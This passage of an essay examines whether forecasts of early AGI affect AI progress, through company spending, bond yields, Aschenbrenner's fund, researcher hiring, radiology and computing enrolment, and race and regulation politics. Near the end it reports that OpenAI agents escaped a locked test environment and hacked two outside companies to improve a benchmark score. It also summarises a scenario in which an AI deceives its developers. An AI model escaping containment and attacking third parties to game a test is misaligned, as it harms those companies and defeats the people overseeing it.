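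Sarma and colleagues raise two other possibilities. Companies may spend because they fear what would happen if a competitor succeeded first, however likely they think success is. They may also have so much capital and so few attractive investments that the scale of spending partly reflects the structure of the market. The second explanation made more sense in 2024 than it does now, because spare cash could lead a company to spend all it has but would be unlikely to lead it to spend more.

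Fear of rivals is harder to test as an explanation. All four companies raised their investment plans during 2026, which could be a reaction to each other or to a general rise in demand. This explanation also partly overlaps with the forecasting one, because companies are more afraid of falling behind if they think the race will end soon, and what they have heard from developers may be one reason they think so.

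The fall in AI shares in July 2026 is a rough test of how much investors' mood affects AI spending. Shares in several AI infrastructure companies lost more than a third of their value that month, as investors worried about heavy spending and higher borrowing costs. Yet the four companies with the largest budgets barely changed their combined plan for the year, which was $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. Only Microsoft cut its plan, because its suppliers were late. The companies had already signed contracts, so a longer slump might have had more effect.

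OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on what investors believe, because they must raise outside money to meet their commitments. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion in one funding round and Anthropic raised $65 billion in another. If forecasts of AGI influence the supply of compute, they probably do so more through rounds like these than through Amazon's budget.

#### Counting the same forecast twice

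Companies' spending can't independently confirm their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues warn that the biggest spenders often make the boldest claims about timelines. Their forecasts justify the spending, and the spending then makes the forecasts look credible.

Deals between developers and their suppliers add to the problem. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, which agreed to spend over $100 billion on AWS over ten years. The investment appears to show confidence in Anthropic, and the contract appears to show demand for Amazon's data centres, but the two companies negotiated them together and each gains if the other does well.

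Research can be circular in the same way. The economists Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter, which finds that AI investment implies very high expected economic growth, with a lot of uncertainty. The model uses the industry's own forecasts as one of its inputs. Whitfill and colleagues likewise take future compute from OpenAI's projection. This is reasonable for studying what would follow from OpenAI's plans, but their result is not independent evidence of whether OpenAI will carry them out.

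### What bond prices can reveal

Investors in government bonds have less reason than shareholders in AI companies to talk up AI, so their reactions might be better evidence of what people believe. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at US government bonds around the release of major models. Its July 2026 update covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

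Long-term yields, the returns investors get for lending to the government, fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around these releases and stayed lower for weeks. Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by changes in the median forecast of when general AI would arrive on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 that looked like faster progress.

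Many other things move bond prices, so the researchers repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. Movements as extreme as the real ones came up about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, after correction for testing many bonds at once. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance. A second test with different assumptions gave weaker results, at 8% and 15%. The first published version, whose abstract describes releases in 2023 and 2024, had found the same pattern, and its survival in a larger sample is somewhat reassuring.

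The fall in yields is puzzling because faster AI progress should raise them. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or expect AI to kill everyone, so lenders should demand higher interest in either case. In the simplest model, an average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points.

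Other economists have suggested explanations for falling yields that don't require investors to be more pessimistic about growth. AI may shift wealth towards people who save a lot and want safe investments. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, co-written by the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, argues that good news about AI improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer. A further complication is that, in Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't settle which explanation is right.

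The study is decent evidence that bond investors treat new models as news about the whole economy. It doesn't show when those investors expect AGI, and it doesn't isolate the effect of forecasts, because it looks at releases of products that investors can try for themselves. A more direct test of forecasts would use days when a prominent insider published a new timeline and no developer released anything.

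The bond movements also don't suggest a strong feedback loop through cheaper borrowing. If a company's interest rate fell by the same tenth of a percentage point, it would save $100 million a year on $100 billion of debt.

### A forecaster with a hedge fund

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay in which he predicted AGI within a few years and an enormous expansion of chips, data centres and power stations to support it. The following month he launched an investment fund based on the essay, under the same name. Faber reported in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (2026) that the fund bought shares in companies that would supply the expansion and bet against software companies. It also bought a stake in Anthropic, which made Aschenbrenner an insider again, this time as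 an investor.

By June 2026, the fund had gained more than 1,000% since its launch, according to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026). It had also borrowed heavily, with reported leverage of up to 400%. If that means it held $4 of shares for every $1 of investors' money, a 25% fall in the shares would wipe out the investors. In July, four of its largest holdings fell by more than 35%.

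Lenders demanded more cash, and the fund sold about $16 billion of shares to the investment firm Citadel in less than 24 hours. 李 adds in *AI“神童”折戟华尔街*, an article on the "AI prodigy's" fall, that the fund kept about $5 billion of Anthropic shares. According to Son, its assets peaked at $45 billion in July and were around $10 billion after the sale. Faber calls it a $24 billion fund, and the gap between his figure and Son's peak probably reflects borrowed money.

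Aschenbrenner's fund lost 65% in the third quarter, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. That quarter, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent a record amount on the kind of infrastructure he had predicted. His forecast of the build-out was holding up, so the loss is poor evidence against his timeline. The fund's earlier gains were equally poor evidence for it, since share prices depend on what other investors expect as well as on what happens.

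Investors' returns depended more on when they invested than on the forecast. 李 reports that the fund returned 439% in the first half of 2026. If that figure and Hedgeweek's are comparable, someone who invested in January was still up by nearly 90% at the end of September, while someone who invested in July had lost about two thirds. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) describes other investors closely tracking the fund's moves, and Son describes people searching its quarterly filings for tips.

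The fund's reported holdings fell by 92% in the third quarter, but Beren (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*, cautions that the fund may not have retreated from AI. The filings mainly cover shares listed in America, are published weeks after the quarter ends, and leave out private stakes like the one in Anthropic.

When a fund buys shares on the stock market, the money goes to whoever sold them, not to buying chips. The purchase affects compute indirectly, because a higher share price lets a company such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, raise new money on better terms. The fund was also small compared with the $720 billion or more that the four largest spenders planned for the year. It therefore probably had little effect on the date of AGI, except perhaps through the investors who copied it.

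Aschenbrenner's trades are good evidence that he believed what he wrote, because he could lose a lot if he was wrong. They also gave him a reason to want others to believe it soon, since a leveraged fund can run out of cash long before a forecast for the end of the decade comes true.

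## What hiring and career data show

A developer with plenty of chips still needs people who can train models on them, and few people can. A forecast of early AGI could draw more people with these skills into AI development, which would tend to speed it up. It could also discourage students from taking the degrees that lead to this work, which would slow development, though only years later.

### What developers pay researchers

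In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, denied it, according to Entrepreneur, but by the end of the month eight OpenAI researchers had joined Meta's new superintelligence team. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Bosworth told employees some offers did reach $100 million, as total pay, not as a bonus. For comparison, the median pay of S&P chief executives in 2024 was $17.1 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Meta also reportedly offered the engineer Andrew Tulloch up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that report "inaccurate and ridiculous", and Tulloch had not accepted an offer when Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) came out.

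OpenAI pays its staff an average of about $1.5 million in shares. Fortune (2026) calculates that this is six times what Google paid before it went public. CTech puts OpenAI's spending on salaries and benefits at 46% of revenue, compared with 15% at Google and 6% at Facebook in the year before they listed. Fortune gives almost the same percentage for shares alone, so one of the two publications has probably mislabelled its figure.

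Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, connected his hiring to a timeline when he announced the new team, telling staff that superintelligence was "coming into sight". He may well have believed it, but he also had reason to say it to people he wanted to recruit or keep.

High pay alone doesn't show that companies expect AGI soon, because it makes sense even without AGI. Meta's capital spending for 2026 is at least $135 billion, so a researcher who found a way to get 1% more out of it would be worth over a billion dollars to the company even if AGI never arrived. Pay was also rising long before the current AGI timelines. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, DeepMind's staff cost about $345,000 each in 2014, top AI pay reached $500,000 by 2017, and packages for leading engineers passed $700,000 around 2023. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes Meta's recruiting campaign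 as partly a continuation of an older competition for recruits, in which OpenAI had also used very large packages.

Contract terms might be better evidence of people's forecasts than total pay. Someone who expects AGI within two years should care much more about this year's pay than shares due in year six. Meta reportedly offered some recruits $100 million in the first year, and OpenAI has given new employees ownership of their shares sooner. But companies also pay early just to outbid each other, and Tulloch's reported package ran for at least six years.

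Fortune (2025) cites the venture capitalist Deedy Das as saying that some researchers turned Meta down to work at OpenAI or Anthropic. They may have thought those companies were closer to AGI, but they may also have preferred the colleagues there or expected the shares to rise more. Das's firm has invested in Anthropic, so he is not a neutral source.

A few people have given an AI timeline as their reason for a career decision. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Alice Blair had left MIT because she feared AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She became a writer for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, so her expectation of early AGI led her to work on reducing the danger rather than on building the technology.

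#### What the moves do to progress

When eight people leave OpenAI for Meta, the total number of AI researchers stays the same. Progress could still speed up if they get more compute or bring methods that Meta lacked, or slow down if their old teams struggle without them. A forecast would affect progress more if it drew people into AI who would otherwise have worked on something else.

Universities have supplied many of those people. Stanford's AI Index found that the share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who went into industry rose from about 41% in 2011 to about 71% in 2022. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left for companies between 2004 and 2018, and found that students at the affected universities later started fewer AI companies. Most of this movement came before developers were publishing dates for AGI, so pay and access to compute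 are likelier causes than those forecasts. Hiring professors can also do harm later, because those who leave stop training students.

### Radiology after Hinton's warning

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks then working part-time at Google, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. Inside Story quotes him more fully, and there he concedes that "it might be ten years" but adds that there were plenty of radiologists already. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Gans separates the prediction about reading images, which was within Hinton's expertise, from the advice about training, which depended on many other things.

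#### How the warning could cause a shortage

Students who choose radiology are betting on the job market many years ahead. In the United States, according to The New Republic, they spend four years in medical school, one in general medicine, four in radiology training and then one or two in further specialisation. If a forecast put students off, hospitals therefore wouldn't notice for years, and would then need years to recover.

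*Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?* (2021) treats such forecasts as an ethical matter because patients may face a shortage of doctors if students believe exaggerated claims, although students should choose another field if the claims are right.

Suppose a country trains 1,200 radiologists a year and loses one in six of these trainees each year for five years, with no spare applicants to replace them. It ends up with 1,000 fewer radiologists. Hospitals won't need them if AI has taken over the whole job by then, but if AI is ten years late, hospitals will be short of staff for much of that decade.

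Radiologists could be in short supply even if AI learned to read scans as soon as forecast. Gans puts diagnosis at only about a third of a radiologist's time. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that America's public insurance programmes pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. So a correct forecast about the technology could still mislead students about the job. A shortage would also raise radiologists' pay and give hospitals more reason to buy AI, so the warning could help bring about some of the automation it predicted.

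#### What medical students said

In March 2018, researchers surveyed 322 Canadian medical students. Of the 70 who ranked radiology first, 48.6% said AI made them anxious about choosing it, according to AuntMinnie's *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?*. HealthExec's *AI causing anxiety for some medical students* reports that a sixth of the students who would otherwise have ranked radiology first did not because of AI. A later survey across 32 American medical schools found the same fraction, Becker's Hospital Review reported.

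Smaller surveys showed larger effects. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* covered 101 students in São Paulo, 26 of whom had considered radiology at some point. Of those 26, 11 had dropped the idea because of AI and seven for other reasons. In *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, 9.6% of 281 students said they would change their choice of specialty because of AI, and another 33.8% said they might.

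Some trainees still have this worry. In a recent survey of 401 Canadian students and residents (doctors training in a specialty), 33% of those drawn to radiology said AI discouraged them, while 13% said it encouraged them. These figures come from a summary by the software company RT Medical, and they are hard to reconcile with its statement that AI had influenced 91% of those interested in the field.

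These surveys are good evidence that AI discouraged some students, but they don't separate the effect of Hinton's forecast from that of other things students had heard or seen. A student who tells a researcher that AI is discouraging may still apply.

#### What students did

American medical graduates get specialist training places through an annual national process called the Match. The table gives figures for diagnostic radiology from APDR, the association of radiology programme directors. A higher number in the third column means weaker competition.

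| Match year | Places | Places per 100 applicants | Unfilled places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,099 | 55 | 10 |
| 2019 | 1,117 | 61 | 18 |
| 2020 | 1,146 | 64 | 35 |
| 2021 | 1,139 | 60 | 17 |
| 2022 | 1,155 | 53 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1,176 | 50 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1,186 | 52 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1,230 | 57 | 20 |

In *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates*, Futela, Malhotra and colleagues found that competition for radiology residencies rose sharply between 2016 and 2018, just after Hinton's warning, and followed no consistent trend after that. Competition weakened between 2018 and 2020, which could be a delayed effect, since students who had heard the warning early in medical school would have been applying at about that time.

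Marit Health's *The Radiology Shortage AI Was Supposed to Prevent* argues that the prediction caused the shortage. That is hard to believe because, by its own figures, the share of American medical students applying to radiology reached a 25-year low of 3.8% in 2015, a year before the prediction.

The number of radiology applicants has fallen again since its 2023 peak, by 14% to 1,741 in 2026, according to RT Medical. The radiologist Francis Deng thinks uncertainty about AI may be part of the reason, along with the economics of the field. AI had improved greatly by then, so these students could have been reacting to the technology itself. The decline also extended beyond radiology. APDR's preliminary figures for the 2026 Match show that applicants fell by 3.8% in a year in radiology and by 6% across all specialties.

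The number of training places limits the supply of new radiologists more than the number of applicants does. Over the eight years in the table, programmes left 105 of 9,248 places unfilled, or about 1%. Even if Hinton's warning caused all of these vacancies, the country would have lost about 105 radiologists. The warning could have done more harm by persuading hospitals or Congress to fund fewer places. The number of places grew by 12% over the period, though it might have grown faster without the warning.

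#### What happened to the jobs

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in the past decade, according to an economist Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. Employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, and average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year.

Demand for scans explains much of the shortage. Marit Health cites a study of 167 American practices in which the number of examinations grew by 31% between early 2018 and early 2024, while the number each radiologist read per day barely changed. Radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners, are also in short supply. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer of them than a labour market of its size would normally have. Hinton warned only about the people who read scans, so his warning is unlikely to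 have caused the shortage of technologists.

In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That fairly describes his prediction, but his advice to stop training radiologists clearly applied to the whole job.

### The fall in computer science enrolment

Radiology kept nearly all its training places full, whereas American computer science courses are losing students quickly. National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), published in October, gives these changes from a year earlier:

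| Level | Computer and information science | Health subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year undergraduate | −12.4% | +6.2% |
| Two-year undergraduate | −12.3% | +4.3% |
| Graduate | −10.4% | +2.0% |

The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions affordability, new limits on federal loans to graduate students, and uncertainty about AI in technology fields. The loan limits can't explain much of the undergraduate decline. High costs should reduce enrolment in other subjects too, yet total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%.

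First-time, full-time graduate enrolment across science, engineering and health fell by about 10% between 2024 and 2025, according to *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026). Tighter visa rules may have contributed, since many graduate students in computing come from abroad.

Most of the undergraduate fall must therefore have a cause particular to computing, but that cause need not be a forecast. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes how colleges expanded during a boom in demand from students who saw the subject as a route to prosperity. Some of those students would have chosen another subject once graduates started struggling to find work, whatever the cause. Others have seen AI write working programs and could worry about a programming career without hearing any forecast. Students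 heard the forecasts during the same years, so we can't tell from the timing how much of the fall the forecasts caused.

There is also little sign that talk of AGI is attracting school students to AI as a subject. Nova Learning's *Student Interest Is Shifting From Computer Science & AI Toward Engineering* (2026) found that the share of students naming computer science or AI as their main interest fell from 42.3% to 27.9% in a year, and AI had the largest drop of any single subject. The surveys covered only students in Nova Learning's network, 463 in one year and 677 in the next, so the change may partly reflect who responded.

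Even a large drop in enrolment would take years to affect AI research. A student who starts a four-year degree in 2026 finishes in 2030, two years after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher, and a PhD takes several years more. The drop would therefore barely affect AI progress if the short timelines are right. If progress is slower, developers may have fewer people to hire in the 2030s, which could delay an automated researcher slightly further.

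### How to measure the effect of a forecast

*Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* found that students who had been taught about AI were less likely to rule out radiology. In the American survey, students who had heard about AI from classmates, relatives or radiologists were more likely to rank the field lower because of AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology*. Both results suggest that what students hear affects their interest in radiology, but students partly choose their courses and conversations, and someone who already has doubts about radiology may ask more people about AI.

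Random assignment would remove that problem. The economists Matthew Wiswall and Basit Zafar used it at New York University, where they gave students true figures for earnings in different fields and found that many revised both their expectations and the subject they intended to study. Researchers could randomly assign students to see short or long AI timelines, then check which courses they take. The effect may be small, and a study would need about 3,200 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 8% in the share choosing computing.

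Developers hold the most useful records on recruitment. They could compare job applications in the weeks before and after a prominent forecast, using applications to other technology companies as a control. They would need to choose dates when no developer released a new model. They could also ask everyone who receives an offer when they expect AGI and what they would do if they turned the job down. The second answer matters as much, because a recruit who would otherwise have joined a rival adds much less to overall progress than one who would have stayed at a university.

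## What public documents show about racing and regulation

A government or company board can respond to a forecast within days, while students may take years. Governments and boards also leave letters, emails, reports and laws, which sometimes show why they acted. Political scientists use such records for process tracing, which means following a suspected cause step by step to its supposed effect. If a forecast influenced a decision, there should be evidence that the decision-makers received it, gave it as a reason, and then did something they wouldn't otherwise have done.

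Forecasts helped start the American atomic bomb programme. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany seemed to be interested. An adviser took the letter to Roosevelt in October, and Roosevelt replied that he had set up a board to investigate, but the first grant was only $6,000. A less famous British forecast probably had more effect. Roosevelt approved a far larger effort in 1941, after British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943.

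The last step is usually the hardest to establish. Officials often quote a forecast to justify something they had already decided, so it helps to know what they were planning before they saw it. A lack of documents doesn't prove much, because a conversation over dinner may leave no record.

### Racing between companies

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied that the idea was probably worth discussing, and they launched OpenAI with others that December. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company. It is unusually direct evidence that a belief about a rival helped create a new competitor, though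 Altman expressed the belief privately and gave no date for it.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a commitment that depends on a forecast. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

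Legg's November 2026 forecast of a better than even chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 might seem to meet this condition for Google DeepMind, but OpenAI is still competing. OpenAI could reply that Legg's definition is easier to meet than its own, or that Google DeepMind isn't careful enough to qualify, and it would judge both points itself. The clause therefore gives OpenAI a reason to doubt any forecast that would oblige it to stop competing. The clause's effect on when AGI arrives is also unclear, because OpenAI would lend its staff, and perhaps its chips, to whoever was already ahead.

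OpenAI's leaders also heard early on that racing was dangerous. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes a New Yorker account of a presentation Page Hedley gave to OpenAI executives around 2017. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, had hired Hedley as its policy and ethics adviser. Hedley described how they might avert a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of developers that would work with an international body similar to NATO. He recalls that Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money and how to win. This is one participant's memory, years later, of a colleague he disagreed with, but if it's accurate, Brockman received the warning and didn't act on it.

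### Racing between countries

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which later gave his fund its name, Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give the first country to have it a decisive military advantage. He predicted that the American government would be running its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and he too compared it to the Manhattan Project. Ivanka Trump, the former president's daughter, recommended the essay on social media that September, though she held no office.

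In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used its first recommendation of the year to call for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multi-year contracts and to give AI equipment the highest priority rating in defence supply.

The timing and the shared comparison are weak evidence that Aschenbrenner influenced the Commission. The Manhattan Project is an obvious model for anyone who wants a large government technology programme, as Altman's email shows. The recommendation didn't mention Aschenbrenner or give a date for AGI. In *China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely also found little support in the Commission's report for the idea that China was racing towards AGI.

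Congress didn't take up the proposal at the time. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that his order called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the same comparison the proposal had made. The programme aimed to speed up scientific research with AI, using government data and supercomputers. It was not the crash programme to build AGI that the proposal had called for.

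*AI 2027*, which five forecasters published in April 2025, is a better test because a senior official has said he read it. The lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, and Alexander was a co-author. It describes a fictional American company that automates AI research in 2027 while a Chinese rival follows a few months behind. In one of the story's two endings, the Americans slow down after finding signs that their AI is deceiving them. In the other, they continue because they fear China, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. The authors meant the second ending as a warning.

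Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not do the same. AI 2027 had warned against racing for that reason.

There is no sign that *AI 2027* made Vance more inclined to race. In February 2025, two months before it came out, he told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In July the administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. A government can evidently want to win an AI race without believing that AGI is near. David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, wrote in August that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong, but he continued to argue for American dominance.

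### Whether talk of a race creates one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the philosopher Stephen Cave and the technology-policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. Governments that believe they are in a race have reason to neglect safety, treat foreign researchers as opponents, and regard discussion of risk as a handicap. Their rivals see this and respond, and a real race soon begins. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that leaders present AI as a shared project.

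The atomic bomb supports part of their argument. American and British scientists worked quickly because they feared a German bomb. Late in 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. The Manhattan Project continued even after the forecast that had helped start it was corrected, because by then it had its own budget and momentum, and the war against Japan was still going on.

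The usual reply is that China and the United States are rivals regardless of what people say about AGI. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before AGI timelines were a common subject in Washington. A few weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Forecasts of imminent AGI can't have caused the export restrictions, though officials plainly believed that AI would matter to military power.

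China responded to the restrictions. In May 2024 it created its third national semiconductor fund, with 344 billion yuan, up from about 204 billion for the second in 2019. The first fund dates from 2014, so China would have subsidised chips in any case, but losing access to foreign chips gave it a strong reason to spend more. This fits an account in which the rivalry came first and each side's measures then intensified it.

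#### What China is aiming at

China's goals partly determine whether American talk of a race responds to a real race or helps create one. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Americans have often cited it as the start of the race. But becoming a leading centre of AI innovation is a much broader aim than reaching AGI first.

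Later documents focus on using AI throughout the economy. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. In August the "AI Plus" policy set a target for devices and software agents based on the new generation of AI to reach over 70% penetration by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. A factory can contribute to that target with existing models. In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence of a Chinese state effort to win a race to superintelligence.

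Some Chinese companies do aim to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described it as his company's goal, and in February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it Alibaba's main objective. The government's position is also less clear than the application targets suggest. The official summary of an April 2023 Politburo meeting called for attention to 通用人工智能, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Depending on the translation, the same sentence can read as a bid for AGI or as ordinary industrial policy.

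China could have a secret programme that public documents wouldn't reveal, but a very large one would need huge numbers of chips, which are scarce in China and hard to hide. Evidence up to 2025 showed that China was competing hard in AI, but gave little reason to think its government had organised a sprint to AGI. The RAND exercises assumed such a sprint, so participants' advice applies to a situation that may not exist, though an American crash programme might help bring it about.

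### The same timeline as an argument for speed

In a March 2025 response to a government request for ideas about AI policy, Anthropic forecast that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Amodei has described such a system as one that can carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks with more skill than the most capable people.

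Based on this forecast, Anthropic recommended policies that could speed up AI development in some ways and slow it in others. It wanted the government to test models for national security risks and to tighten export controls on chips. It also asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. More power would help American developers go faster, and export controls would slow Chinese ones. Testing might slow American developers a little, depending on whether they had to wait for the results.

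The administration's July plan included faster construction of power plants and data centres and some government evaluation of models, but it did not require developers to pass a test before release. Anthropic welcomed the overlap with its proposals, but this doesn't show that its forecast influenced the plan, because the government had received more than 10,000 comments and had wanted to expand energy production since January. If the forecast had any effect, officials seem to have adopted the proposals that already suited them.

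In its submission that month, OpenAI used the race more directly for its own commercial benefit. It asked for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted work, and warned that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use such data and American ones could not. A government afraid of losing to China has a reason to accept OpenAI's copyright argument beyond its legal merits.

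Hanna and Bender (2025), who are critics of the industry, argue in *The Myth of AGI* that promises of AGI helped motivate both Stargate, a data-centre venture involving OpenAI, and a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. When Trump announced Stargate at a press conference in January 2025, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, one of its main investors, said AGI was coming "very, very soon". Son's remark directly links Stargate to AGI, but it shows how the investors presented the venture, which isn't necessarily why they paid for it.

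The link between forecasts of rapid progress and the proposed ban on state AI laws is weaker. The ban's supporters mostly said that companies couldn't cope with 50 different sets of rules and that China would benefit. Expectations of rapid progress also helped its opponents. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill without noticing the ban, turned against it because nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Uncertainty about AI's future became a reason to let states keep regulating, whereas Belsunces Gonçalves argues that hype about AGI makes regulation look obsolete.

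### From warnings to proposed laws

By 2026 Anthropic was using the speed of AI progress mainly to argue for binding rules. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and politics to Treebeard, a slow-moving tree who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He wrote that four years earlier models could hardly program at all, but that they now did most of the programming at the big AI developers. Lawmakers who wait for a danger to become obvious may not have time to pass a law about it.

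That same month, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for what governments should do in the near term. The Decoder reported that under it, developers would have to release a risk report at least every six months and tell the government about serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also hire an independent evaluator, through a system meant to keep them from choosing the most lenient one. The government could block risky models. Congress would override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

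On 21 July OpenAI disclosed attacks by its own agents. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later suggested that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

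A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed it. Willison (2026) reported that by 2 August it had 1,324 signatories, including Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI backed the effort in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it.

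The employees asked for a way to slow AI development but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In September, Amodei went further and argued for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's accident had shown what misaligned agents might do. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones.

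His plan had three parts. Each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation between competitors difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

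The accident makes it hard to isolate the effect of forecasts on these proposals. Altman became more willing to slow down after the accident at his own company. Amodei's forecast about a botnet was partly an extrapolation from the same accident. People who signed the July statement may have been reacting to the accident or to what they expected next, and most were probably reacting to both.

#### The law Amodei wants

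In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the law would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and would let the government block training or releases.

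Amodei still opposes a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also wants to keep export controls on China while seeking its cooperation on safety. These positions are consistent if a lead gives a country time to slow down, since a country a year ahead can slow down by nearly a year and still be first. But Amodei wants to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, so if Chinese developers are closer than that, his plan requires either their cooperation or export controls strict enough to widen the gap. A forecast that China is catching up would weaken the case for slowing down, even for someone who shares all of Amodei's beliefs about the danger.

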